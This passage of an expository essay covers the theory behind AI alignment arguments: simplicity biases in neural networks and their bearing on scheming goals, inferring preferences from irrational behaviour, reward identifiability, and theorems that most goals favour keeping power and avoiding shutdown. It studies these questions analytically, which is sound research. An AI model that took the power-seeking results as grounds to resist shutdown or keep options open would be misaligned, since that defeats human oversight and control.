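A bias towards simple functions is not always useful either. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched for the best activation function for each of more than 20 datasets. Their program repeatedly trained a network with a fixed activation function, then adjusted the function to improve performance on new data. For image classification, a search that began from ReLU ended at a smooth variant already in wide use, and the gain was small. The researchers then had networks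 predict the digit in each image as a number instead of choosing among ten classes. The images and correct answers were the same, but the new activation functions now clearly beat ReLU by computing more complex functions. Changing how the answer was written was enough to change which bias worked best.

We can also bias a network toward any function we like, as Müller did with a universal machine. We start with one of Mingard and colleagues' networks and a fixed list $g$ of 128 random bits, one for each input, and build a second network that flips the first one's output wherever $g$ has a 1. The second network then produces $g$ with the same probability that the first produces "always 0". So the ranking of functions by simplicity has the grade *none* over the class of all architectures. The proposal's strength is that a developer's network has one particular architecture, and nobody has to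 argue that it is the natural one.

### What training adds

$P(f)$ describes networks with random weights, but developers train networks with gradient descent. If gradient descent found a typical setting of the weights among those that fit the data, $P(f)$ would be enough to describe trained networks too. Mingard and colleagues found that a calculation from $P(f)$ reproduced the main pattern in their trained networks, but other experiments had given conflicting results about how well this works.

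Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tested it on small image classifiers whose weights were all limited to $+1$ and $-1$. Their main network had about 76,000 parameters. Nobody could check every setting, so they used a random walk that avoids settings of kinds it has already visited often, which let them estimate how many settings fit all the training images and how accurate these were on new ones. The results for the main network on MNIST were:

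| Training images | Typical setting that fits the data | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

The gap generally shrank with more data in the other networks too. This explains why earlier experiments disagreed, since the one that found a large advantage for gradient descent used at most 32 training examples. But a gap of 13.5 points is still large, so the architecture alone does not determine the outcome. For a real system, the relevant measure is the probability that *training* ends at a given function. This probability depends on the architecture, the training data, the step size and the other training settings. These are all facts about the system, but they make the measure specific to one way of training it.

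### Flatness depends on how the weights are scaled

A popular measure of a single trained network's simplicity is how flat the *loss* (the network's error) is around its weights. If we can change the weights a good deal without raising the loss, we need fewer digits to write them down, so a flat minimum seems simpler than a sharp one.

Consider a network that multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$, and suppose the right answer is the input itself. Let the loss be

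$$L(w_1, w_2) = (w_1w_2 - 1)^2 .$$

The weights $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ compute the same function, and both have zero loss. The usual measures of flatness come from the *Hessian*, the table of second derivatives of the loss. Its *trace* adds up the curvature in the direction of each weight. Wherever $w_1w_2 = 1$, the second derivatives are $2w_2^2$ and $2w_1^2$, so

$$\text{trace} = 2\,(w_1^2 + w_2^2).$$

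The trace is 4 at $(1, 1)$ and about 200 at $(10, 0.1)$. At $(a, 1/a)$ it grows without limit as $a$ increases, although the function stays the same.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu et al., 2017) proved that deep ReLU networks have the same problem. Multiplying all the weights coming into a ReLU unit by 10 makes its output 10 times larger, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 restores the original function. Every such network therefore has equivalents that are as sharp as we like but make exactly the same predictions on new data. Dinh and colleagues also point out that more general changes of coordinates can drastically reshape the loss around a minimum.

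Several researchers replied with measures that rescaling does not affect, including *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). A simple measure of this sort multiplies each curvature by the square of its weight before adding them up. In the example this gives

$$w_1^2 \cdot 2w_2^2 + w_2^2 \cdot 2w_1^2 = 4\,(w_1w_2)^2 = 4$$

at both points. The repair works for rescaling and fails for other changes. Suppose the computer stores numbers $v_1$ and $v_2$ and uses their cubes as the weights. The same formula, applied to the stored numbers, gives 36 at every minimum instead of 4.

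Flatness in the original coordinates can still matter, because gradient descent steps in those coordinates. Near a minimum with curvature $h$, a step of size $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1 - \eta h$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the factor is 0.6 at $(1, 1)$, so training settles there. At $(10, 0.1)$ it is about $-19$, so training moves away from the minimum. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) analyses larger networks built from repeated multiplication. It confirms that their minima can be arbitrarily sharp and finds that training favours flat ones. Sharpness can therefore help predict where a training run will end, but it does not measure how simple the function is. It also does not reliably predict performance on new data. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports synthetic tasks on which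 both sharp and flat networks generalise perfectly.

### The local learning coefficient

*Singular learning theory*, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures how fast the volume of good weights shrinks as we demand a lower loss. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of weights near a minimum $w^*$ whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the loss at $w^*$. For small $\varepsilon$,

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(\log 1/\varepsilon)^{m-1}.$$

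The exponent $\lambda$ is the *local learning coefficient*, which *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2025) introduced as a complexity measure for neural networks. The *multiplicity* $m$ matters much less. When $m = 1$, halving $\varepsilon$ divides the volume by $2^\lambda$, so specifying weights that are good enough takes $\lambda$ more bits.

If the loss curves upwards in every direction, $\lambda$ is half the number of weights. It is smaller when some changes to the weights leave the loss unchanged. In the two-weight example, the minima form the curve $w_1w_2 = 1$, and the weights with a loss below $\varepsilon$ form a thin strip around it. The strip is about seven times narrower at $(10, 0.1)$ than at $(1, 1)$. But dividing $\varepsilon$ by 100 makes it ten times narrower at both points, because its width is proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ everywhere. So $\lambda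 = 1/2$ at both.

The same reasoning covers any smooth change of coordinates that has a smooth inverse. Close to $w^*$, such a change multiplies every small volume by a factor that stays between two positive numbers. This factor can alter $c$ but not the exponent, so the coefficient stays exactly the same. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that Lau and colleagues proved this invariance. The number of bits, $-\log_2 V(\varepsilon)$, changes by at most a constant, as Kolmogorov complexity does when the reference machine changes.

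The inverse has to be smooth too. For a single weight $w$ with loss $w^2$, the coefficient is 1/2. If we store $v$ and use $w = v^3$, the loss becomes $v^6$ and the coefficient drops to 1/6, because the inverse, the cube root, has infinite slope at zero. Changing the architecture can also change the coefficient.

After $n$ examples, a learner that updates probabilities over weights by Bayes' rule has nearly ruled out weights whose average loss is much more than $1/n$ above the minimum. The remaining volume is about $n^{-\lambda}$. Suppose two regions fit the data equally well, with $\lambda$ values of 10 and 12. If their constants $c$ are equal, then after 1,000 examples the region with the lower $\lambda$ has $1{,}000^2$, or a million, times the probability of the other. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it a central open question whether gradient descent also favors regions with lower $\lambda$.

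### From volume to program length

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, connected these volumes to Solomonoff induction. Take a Bayesian learner that starts with equal probability on all weights inside a large cube, and choose any setting $w^*$ in it. Let $C(w^*, \varepsilon)$ be $-\log_2$ of the share of the cube in which the network's predictions match those of $w^*$ on every possible input, to within $\varepsilon$ bits of log-probability. After $N$ examples,

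$$\text{total loss of the learner} \;\le\; \text{total loss of } w^* + C(w^*, \varepsilon) + N\varepsilon .$$

The proof is the same as for the limit on total error, with the volume share replacing $2^{-K}$. If one part in $2^{1000}$ of the cube matches a good predictor to within 0.01 bits, the learner loses at most 1,100 bits more than that predictor over 10,000 examples. The bound holds even if the inputs change after training, for example from outdoor to indoor photographs of animals. However, it requires the weights to match the predictor on all inputs, whereas the volume in singular learning theory depends only on average loss over the training distribution. Bushnaq leaves open whether $C$ also grows in proportion to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, with a constant like $\lambda$.

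$C$ is used in place of program length, but nobody has shown that the two are equal up to a constant. Bushnaq conjectures that a universal machine with enough time and memory can match any network, with an overhead for describing the architecture and some rounding error. The reverse would require a network to match any program, with an overhead for encoding a universal machine in its weights. Bushnaq expects this to fail for some architectures, because the proof's definition of a network also covers a family of polynomials that cannot run programs. Transformers, the usual architecture for language models, can run programs if they write out intermediate steps. But in Bushnaq's attempts at a proof for them, the program's length was multiplied by a factor greater than one, because the weights that the program does not use must be harmless whatever their values. If the factor were 2, a program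 of 5,000 bits could take 10,000, and the difference would grow with the program's length instead of staying below a fixed constant.

The learning coefficient also depends on more than a program's length. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) defines it for Turing machines whose code may contain errors, and shows that error correction while the program runs limits how large the coefficient can be. A program that tolerates mistakes in its code has more nearby variants that work, so its volume is larger.

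Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved a tighter link for *looped* transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly, when their weights have limited precision. Developers often penalise large weights during training, and Musat considered the smallest total weight, suitably scaled, with which such a network can compute $f$. As functions become more complex, its ratio to

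$$\frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)}$$

approaches one. A function with a complexity of a million bits needs a total of roughly 50,000. The choice of universal machine drops out of this limit, but the theorem cannot settle a comparison between two functions that differ by 50 bits. It also describes the best possible network, whether or not training finds it. Musat's partial results suggest that random weights do not reproduce the universal prior in these networks. As the networks grow, independent random weights give either almost no networks with small total weight or almost only networks that never produce any output.

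### From functions to goals

The probability that training produces a given function doesn't depend on a programming language, but it does depend on the system being trained. Mingard and colleagues' networks with spreads of 1 and 8 had the same layers and units, yet a typical function was simple in one and complex in the other.

People who argue about scheming want to compare goals, but many functions could count as the behaviour of a system with a given goal. To find the probability of a goal, we would have to decide which functions count and add up their probabilities. Deciding is hardest for inputs unlike any in training, and it also matters most there because systems with different goals may start to act differently.

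Nobody can compute this sum for a large model, even with an agreed list. A sample of 100 million random networks gives little direct information about any function rarer than one in 100 million, and a language model's behaviour is vastly rarer than that. The alternative is to look inside a trained network for its representation of a goal and measure how much of the network that representation takes up. This requires a way to identify the representation, and rotating a network's activations can change which directions look meaningful without changing what the network does.

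## Inferring what an irrational agent wants from its behaviour

The usual way to learn a person's goals is to infer them from what the person does. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is a method for recovering a reward function from the actions of someone pursuing it, so that an AI system can pursue it too. But people make systematic mistakes, so an observer has to decide which actions were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that neither more observation nor a preference for simple explanations can determine which actions these are.

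### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person using two components. A *reward function* $R$ gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. A *planner* $p$, which contains all the person's rationality and biases, is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The observer knows the policy $\pi = p(R)$ completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, but doesn't know $p$ or $R$.

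Suppose someone in a café can have tea or coffee and always takes tea. At least three pairs of planner and reward fit.

| | Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | takes the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-rational | takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| Indifferent | takes tea whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 |

An assistant will bring tea if it believes the first pair and coffee if it believes the second. According to the third pair, it makes no difference what the assistant brings.

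The general theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward. This is true because a planner can ignore the reward and always return the policy. Even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour therefore rules out no reward function. The theorem doesn't depend on description length, so it holds exactly, whichever language is used to measure that length.

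This ignorance can lead to large losses. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever an assistant does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss. In the café, an assistant that always brings tea would lose 2 points if tea were worth −1 and coffee 1. Tossing a coin to choose the drink limits the expected loss to 1 point, and no other strategy has a better worst case.

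### Why short descriptions don't help

When too many hypotheses fit the data, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity $K_L(p, R)$ in a language $L$. They then extend the three café explanations to everything a person does:

- The indifferent planner $p_\pi$ always returns $\pi$, and the reward is zero everywhere.
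- The greedy planner $p_g$ takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward $R_\pi$ is 1 for whatever action the person takes and 0 for the others. On this account, someone who misses a train wanted to miss it.
- The planner $-p_g$ takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is $-R_\pi$.

They call these pairs *degenerate*. We can build each of them from any pair that fits the behaviour, by running that pair's planner on its reward to get $\pi$ and then adding a short wrapper. We call these three operations $F_1$, $F_2$ and $F_3$. A fourth, $F_4$, turns $(p, R)$ into $(-p, -R)$, where $-p$ is the planner that reverses the sign of any reward before applying $p$. The two sign changes cancel, so the behaviour stays the same.

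A language is *c-reasonable* if none of the four operations adds more than $c$ bits to any pair:

$$K_L(F_i(p,R)) \le K_L(p,R) + c .$$

Two results follow.

**The degenerate pairs are within $c$ bits of the minimum.** Let $(p, R)$ be the shortest pair that fits the behaviour, and let $k$ be its complexity. $F_1$ turns this pair into $(p_\pi, 0)$, which therefore has complexity at most $k + c$. Since $(p_\pi, 0)$ also fits the behaviour, its complexity is at least $k$. The same argument with $F_2$ and $F_3$ gives the same bounds for the other two pairs.

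**A reward and its negative have nearly equal complexity.** $F_4$ turns $(p, R)$ into $(-p, -R)$ and adds at most $c$ bits. Applying $F_4$ again restores the original pair, so the lengths of the two pairs differ by at most $c$ bits.

If $c$ is 10 and we weigh each pair by its shortest program, neither sign can have more than 1,024 times the weight of the other. A factor of that size could still matter, but the programming language determines which sign it favours. Control engineers, for example, usually describe an agent as minimising a cost. A program that minimises the cost $-R$ is the same program as an anti-rational planner with reward $-R$, so we can't tell from its length whether the person is sensibly avoiding a harm or perversely avoiding a good.

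Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their result is false in some languages, such as one that encodes the sensible pair as "0" and gives every other pair an extremely long code. They also acknowledge that nobody has found a natural machine that would exclude such languages. Every universal machine is c-reasonable for some $c$, because a fixed program can carry out each operation, but in the example language $c$ would be so large that the two results would be vacuous.

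Their test is still easier to apply than a demand for short interpreters, because we can write the four operations in a given language and count the bits. It also limits how much a language can favour the sensible pair. If $c$ is 10 and the sensible pair has a one-bit code, its negative and all three degenerate pairs have codes of at most 11 bits. The two results hold only among languages judged reasonable, but that judgement is about a few specific operations.

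Counting running time as well as length doesn't help either. The indifferent planner never uses its reward, so it runs about as fast as the policy itself.

### The part that is a conjecture

These proofs leave open whether the sensible pair is also near the minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it isn't and give three reasons.

The sensible pair has to contain a lot of detail about bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why this effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how it varies from person to person.

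What counts as a bias also depends on who is judging. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people's judgements of their own values changed with the order of the questions. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that the sensible pair of planner and reward function contains information that the behaviour does not.

People have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to separate what someone wants from how they pursue it.

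### Kokotajlo's reply

The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replied that Occam's razor may be sufficient after all. Every degenerate pair contains the policy, so describing the pair requires a program that generates the policy. If the shortest such program runs the sensible planner on the sensible reward, then each degenerate pair is the sensible pair plus some extra code, and a search for the shortest pair finds the sensible one first. This holds however complex the sensible pair is, because the behaviour would be equally complex.

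Kokotajlo also argued that the same reasoning would undermine physics. We explain the history of the universe by initial conditions and laws. We could instead use empty initial conditions and a law that lists every event, or initial conditions that contain every event and a law that does nothing. Both are almost as short as the shortest explanation, but few people conclude that simplicity can't help us find the laws of physics.

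Armstrong answered that physicists want to predict what happens, whereas in this problem the observer can already predict everything the person does. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* similarly argues that we attribute preferences to people in order to satisfy them, so predicting behaviour correctly doesn't show that a pair contains the right preferences. Kokotajlo replied that physicists also want to know what *would* have happened under other conditions, and would still need to separate laws from initial conditions even with a complete record of events. One commenter accepted the parallel but concluded that simplicity alone would probably fail in physics too.

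Armstrong's other answer was about biases. The sensible pair determines a *bias function* $B$, which gives the amount by which the person falls short of the best action in each situation. In the degenerate pairs this amount is the same everywhere. A program for the sensible pair therefore has to generate both $\pi$ and $B$, so up to a constant,

$$K(\text{sensible pair}) \;\ge\; K(\pi) + K(B \mid \text{shortest program for } \pi).$$

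The disagreement is about the last term. If Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true, this term is close to zero, because the shortest program for the behaviour already contains the planner and the reward. Armstrong granted that the hypothesis could be true, but thought the lack of a known simple way to derive biases from behaviour was evidence against it. That evidence is weak, because nobody has had the shortest program for a person's behaviour.

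A better reason for doubt is that the hypothesis requires the shortest description of a human brain to consist of a planner and a reward. The commenter would be astonished if people had a reward in their heads that drives what they do. Kokotajlo also suspects that Occam's razor is not enough, and expects the simplest account of behaviour to have many components. People would then have to argue about which components an AI system should serve and which it should improve on.

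Kokotajlo's reply also does little to weaken the result about negatives, which holds even if the sensible pair is the shortest. Kokotajlo pointed out that we can add a pair of cancelling negations to any theory. This is harmless in physics because both versions make the same predictions, but here an assistant would do opposite things depending on which version it followed.

Another commenter suggested using what people say about themselves, such as "I would be exercising if I were more rational". Armstrong replied that speech is also behaviour, and that we need an assumption about when people tell the truth before we can treat what they say as evidence of what they want.

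Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*, and think people must share many of them, since we often agree about each other's wants and mistakes. We can apply these assumptions to the process that produces the behaviour. In their example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She might want to win and judge from the cards that she probably will. Or she might want to flatter Bob by losing, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. These rewards are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. Reading Alice's algorithm would show which reward she has if its variables had accurate names like "cards" and "Bob's behaviour". A brain has no such labels, and neural networks also allow some interpretations that fit trivially.

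### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

Even if we know the planner exactly, some ambiguity remains. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which changes to a reward function leave various kinds of data unchanged. In the paper's setting, the reward $R(s, a, s')$ depends on the current state $s$, the action $a$ and the next state $s'$, and each step of delay multiplies rewards by a discount $\gamma$ below 1.

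*Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number. This multiplies each policy's total reward by that number too, so the best policy stays the best.

*Potential shaping* assigns any number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to each reward. Over a whole path, almost everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

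All paths from the same starting state shift by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

*S′-redistribution* changes the rewards for different next states but keeps each action's average reward the same. Suppose pressing a button turns on a red or a green light with equal probability. The average reward for pressing it is 1 whether both lights give 1 or red gives 102 and green gives −100.

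How much of the reward we can recover depends on the type of data, even with unlimited amounts of it. A *Boltzmann-rational* person chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta \times \text{value}}$, where a higher $\beta$ means more consistent choices. Skalse and colleagues proved the following:

| Data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| Every optimal action in every state | any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
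| A Boltzmann-rational policy with known $\beta$ | potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Boltzmann-noisy comparisons of all possible pieces of behaviour | changes to the rewards of impossible transitions |
| Error-free comparisons of the same pieces | the same, and at least positive scaling |

Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free comparisons because the error rate depends on how close the options are. If $\beta$ is 1 and someone chooses A over B 73% of the time, A is worth 1 point more. A person who never errs would choose A every time, whether it was worth 1 point more or 100. This advantage depends on the errors having exactly the assumed form.

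*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that the reward functions consistent with a Boltzmann-rational policy all rank policies the same way in the environment where we learned the reward, so the ambiguity between them is harmless there. That guarantee no longer holds if the environment's dynamics change at all.

The button example shows why. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 and, in the original environment, pressing the button is worth 1 under both reward functions. If the green light's probability rises to 51%, pressing is still worth 1 under the first function but $0.49 \times 102 - 0.51 \times 100 = -1.02$ under the second, so the best action under the second is now to do nothing. This small change in the environment is enough because the second function's rewards for the two lights are so large.

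The discount has a similar effect. If we learn a shaped reward with discount $\gamma_1$ and use it with $\gamma_2$, the shaping no longer cancels, and what remains is

$$-\Phi(s_0) + (\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma_2^{\,t-1}\,\Phi(s_t).$$

A large enough $\Phi$ makes this sum outweigh the original reward, however close the two discounts are. These cases break the guarantee, but a learning algorithm that prefers small rewards might avoid them in practice. Observing someone in several environments also helps. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that the reward transfers if the environments differ enough for their transition matrices to be linearly independent.

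### Measuring the distance between rewards

To measure the error in an inferred reward, we need a distance that ignores changes without practical effect. Euclidean distance does not ignore them. With a single state and two options, the rewards (1, 0) and (100, 0) are 99 apart even though they represent the same preference, while (1, 0) and (0, 1), which represent opposite preferences, are only about 1.4 apart.

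*STARC* (2023) defines a family of distances that correct this by standardising each reward function first. The version that Skalse and Abate use has three steps:

1. Among all the reward functions that differ only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution, take the smallest. In the example, shaping adds the same number to both options, so (1, 0) becomes (0.5, −0.5).
2. Divide by the length, which removes positive scaling and gives about (0.71, −0.71).
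3. Take half the ordinary distance between the results.

Now (1, 0) and (100, 0) are at distance 0, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at the maximum distance of 1. Two earlier measures, EPIC and DARD, standardise potential shaping but not S′-redistribution.

Skalse and Abate show that STARC distances give both an upper and a lower limit on how much we can lose by optimising the wrong reward. Any other distance with this property agrees with them up to constant factors, so the choice among them has limited effect. But the distance depends on the environment's dynamics and discount factor. The theorems about transfer show that two rewards at distance 0 in one environment can be at distance 1 in another.

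### Wrong models of the person

In practice, researchers assume a planner and use it to infer the reward from behaviour. Skalse and Abate worked out how wrong that assumption can be before the conclusions fail. An algorithm that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no departure from optimality. An algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality still identifies the optimal actions if the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. To recover the ranking of all policies, it can be wrong only about the value of $\beta$.

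Slight errors in the assumed discount or dynamics can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. Most algorithms assume that people discount the future by a constant factor per step, although many behavioural studies suggest that they don't.

"The best actions are the most frequent" is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. It excludes the anti-rational tea drinker, who never takes the best option. It also excludes anyone who usually gives in to a bad habit, so a method that relies on this assumption will infer that such a person wants the habit.

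*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confirms that an error about $\beta$ is harmless in its setting. If the person is twice as consistent as the learner assumes, the learned reward is twice as large and leads to the same choices. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues that no single $\beta$ can describe systematic bias in the human feedback used to train language models. Its method uses a language model to estimate how likely each judgement is to be biased and adjusts $\beta$ accordingly. This improved reward learning even when the method detected bias imperfectly. But whatever the language model treats as bias becomes the normative assumption, and the paper warns of paternalism.

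*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) takes, for each person, an upper limit $\varepsilon$ on how far their behaviour falls short of optimal, and keeps every reward function consistent with that limit. It doesn't assume a particular planner. A small $\varepsilon$ rules out the anti-rational explanation, but no $\varepsilon$ rules out a reward of zero everywhere, because all behaviour is optimal under that reward.

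Learning the planner from data is another option. In a 2020 interview on the AXRP podcast, Rohin Shah described modelling a person as a reward plus a planning module that contains the biases, and learning both. Skalse and Abate note that Shah and colleagues' experiments with this approach ran into significant practical difficulties.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, studied whether an observer can detect bias at all. A user repeatedly chooses between options that succeed or fail with unknown probabilities. The biased user perceives a real success as a success with probability $u$, and a real failure as a success with probability $v$. An option that succeeds with probability $\mu$ therefore appears to succeed with probability

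$$\nu = u\mu + v(1-\mu).$$

With $u = 0.9$, $v = 0.3$ and $\mu = 0.5$, $\nu$ is 0.6. An unbiased user whose option really succeeds 60% of the time, and who starts with the same beliefs, will always make the same choices with the same probabilities, so an observer who sees only the choices can never tell the two users apart.

Biechy and colleagues then let the observer interfere by making an option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user learns that the option has stopped working and abandons it. A user with strong confirmation bias who already believes the option works perceives most of the failures as successes and keeps choosing it. After enough forced failures, one more choice identifies the type of user with as small an error rate as the observer wants, provided the user was confident enough at the start. The test can fail for the fixed bias in the previous example, because when $v$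 is 0, both types of user perceive every forced failure correctly, so the failures don't distinguish them.

This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, whose observer already knows how the person would respond to every intervention. The test works because it compares two specified models of the user, both of which assume the user wants successes. Someone who enjoys the option whether or not it succeeds would also stay, and the test would count that preference as a bias.

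## Theorems that most goals favour keeping power

Even if an agent's behaviour doesn't reveal its goal, we could predict what it will do if the same action is best for almost every goal. A robot whose goal is to make coffee, count stars or sort parcels can't achieve it once someone switches the robot off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term *instrumental convergence* for the idea that some means, such as survival and resources, are useful for a wide range of ends. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a version of this idea. In many environments, most reward functions make it best to keep options open, which usually includes avoiding shutdown. As with scheming goals, "most" has no meaning without a measure, and here the measure depends on which states of the world we list as separate.

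### Power as average value

Turner and colleagues consider an environment with a finite list of states and a reward $R(s)$ for each state $s$. Let $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ be the total reward that the best policy earns from $s$ with discount $\gamma$. The *power* of a state is the average of this value over reward functions drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, with two corrections:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

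Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it can no longer affect. The factor in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has power 1/2, the average of one draw. A state that offers a choice between two such end states has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

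An action that leads to more power isn't always more likely to be the best one. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, but the second action is best with probability 2/3. This is possible because power measures how much the agent can gain on average, not how often an action is best.

### One way of being off, or three

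Suppose a robot can switch itself off or keep running. If it keeps running, it has to choose between sorting parcels and sweeping floors, and then do that job forever. It maximises its long-run average reward, so only the reward of its final state matters. If the rewards of the three possible final states (off, sorting and sweeping) are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Two of the three require running, so running is best with probability 2/3.

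Now suppose we notice that the robot can switch off in the hall, the kitchen or the garage, and we list these as three states with separate rewards. Only two of the five end states now require running, so the probability falls to 2/5. We could also merge the two jobs into a single state, "running".

| End states listed | Power after switching off | Power after running | Probability that running is best |
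|---|---|---|---|
| off; running | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| off; parcels; sweeping | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| off in three rooms; parcels; sweeping | 3/4 | 2/3 | 2/5 |

The robot is the same in every row, yet in the last row switching off is even the power-seeking action. With enough splitting, we can bring the probability as close to 0 or 1 as we like, so the probability's grade is *none* over the class of all state descriptions.

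We could keep the answer at 2/3 by giving the three rooms a single shared reward. But then the rewards would no longer be independent, and we would already have to know that the robot's goal treats the rooms alike.

### Counting permutations

Real goals are unlikely to be independent draws, so Turner and colleagues also proved a result for any distribution. A reward function's *orbit* is the set of functions produced by reassigning its rewards to the states in every possible way. If the robot's three end states have rewards of 10, 5 and 0, the orbit has six members, and running is best in four of them.

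The proof pairs up members of the orbit. Whenever switching off is best, swapping its reward with that of sorting parcels makes running best. Different assignments remain different after the swap, so running is best in at least as many members as switching off is. The same argument works for a distribution over reward functions, since we can permute that too. If the rewards are drawn independently from one distribution, permuting them leaves the joint distribution unchanged. Its orbit therefore has only one member, and the majority result must hold for that member.

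This pairing guarantees only half of the orbit. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, proved a stronger bound: if the larger set of outcomes contains $n$ separate copies of the smaller one, at least $n$ times as many members of the orbit favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. The robot's off state has two copies, one for each job, so this bound gives the full 2/3.

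They also showed that the agent doesn't have to be optimal. It is enough that its choice is *retargetable*, meaning that changing some parameter can move the choice from the smaller set to the larger. An agent that picks at random among good enough outcomes has the same tendency. So does an agent that seeks the *lowest* reward, which keeps the robot running in four of the six cases, and a rule that takes a number from 1 to 6 and switches the robot off only on a 1. The tendency comes from how many outcomes lie on each side, so it doesn't require a desire for power.

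The orbit result holds exactly under any relabelling of the states, and the rewards 10, 5 and 0 could be any three different numbers. But splitting the off state into three reverses the result. Five different rewards can be assigned to the five end states in 120 ways, and the highest reward falls on one of the three off states in 72 of them.

### Permuting actions, screens or items

The result also depends on what is rewarded. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with five possible actions. Suppose the player will die unless the first action is "down". If we reward the first action, at least four times as many reward assignments favour one of the fatal actions as favour "down". If we reward what is on the screen 1,000 steps later, most assignments favour "down", because a living player can reach far more screens. They consider rewarding actions less worrying, but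 also less useful in practice.

The strength of the tendency depends on the same choice. When every possible final screen has its own reward, the reward assignments that favour leaving the first room vastly outnumber the others. Suppose instead that the reward is a sum of positive weights for items such as keys and swords, and that the training algorithm can explore three more rooms. A player who stays can collect a key, and one who leaves can also collect a sword. Swapping the two weights proves only that at least half of the weightings favour leaving.

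### Whether the list of states is a free choice

The theorems use a kind of model called a Markov decision process (MDP). A critic quoted in *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics* objected that power depends on arbitrary modelling choices unless someone picks the reward distribution well. Turner replied in *MDPs are not subjective*, agreeing that if death by the red ghost in Pac-Man corresponded to "5 googolplex" states, optimal policies would tend to die at once. But how many states it corresponds to is a fact about how the agent encodes its world, and it doesn't correspond to that many. We may be uncertain about an agent's encoding, but we can't choose it freely.

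This is the same approach as replacing a programming language with a network's own architecture. It works for a game-playing agent whose inputs we know, but it helps less with future systems whose encodings nobody knows. Even a known encoding doesn't determine which differences matter to the agent. A robot's camera records different pixels in the kitchen and the garage, but the robot's goal may give both rooms the same reward.

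Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses state-splitting to pose a dilemma. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. If real agents would do so, developers have an easy way to make them safe. If agents would instead see that the states in Dreamland are much alike, we can't infer much from the fact that shutdown is a single state.

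Turner's answer suggests that agents would enter Dreamland only if their goals distinguished its states. Developers can add states without making an agent care about the differences between them, so Dreamland is a doubtful safety measure. The other half of the dilemma is harder to answer, because counting states predicts behaviour only if we know which states the agent's goals distinguish.

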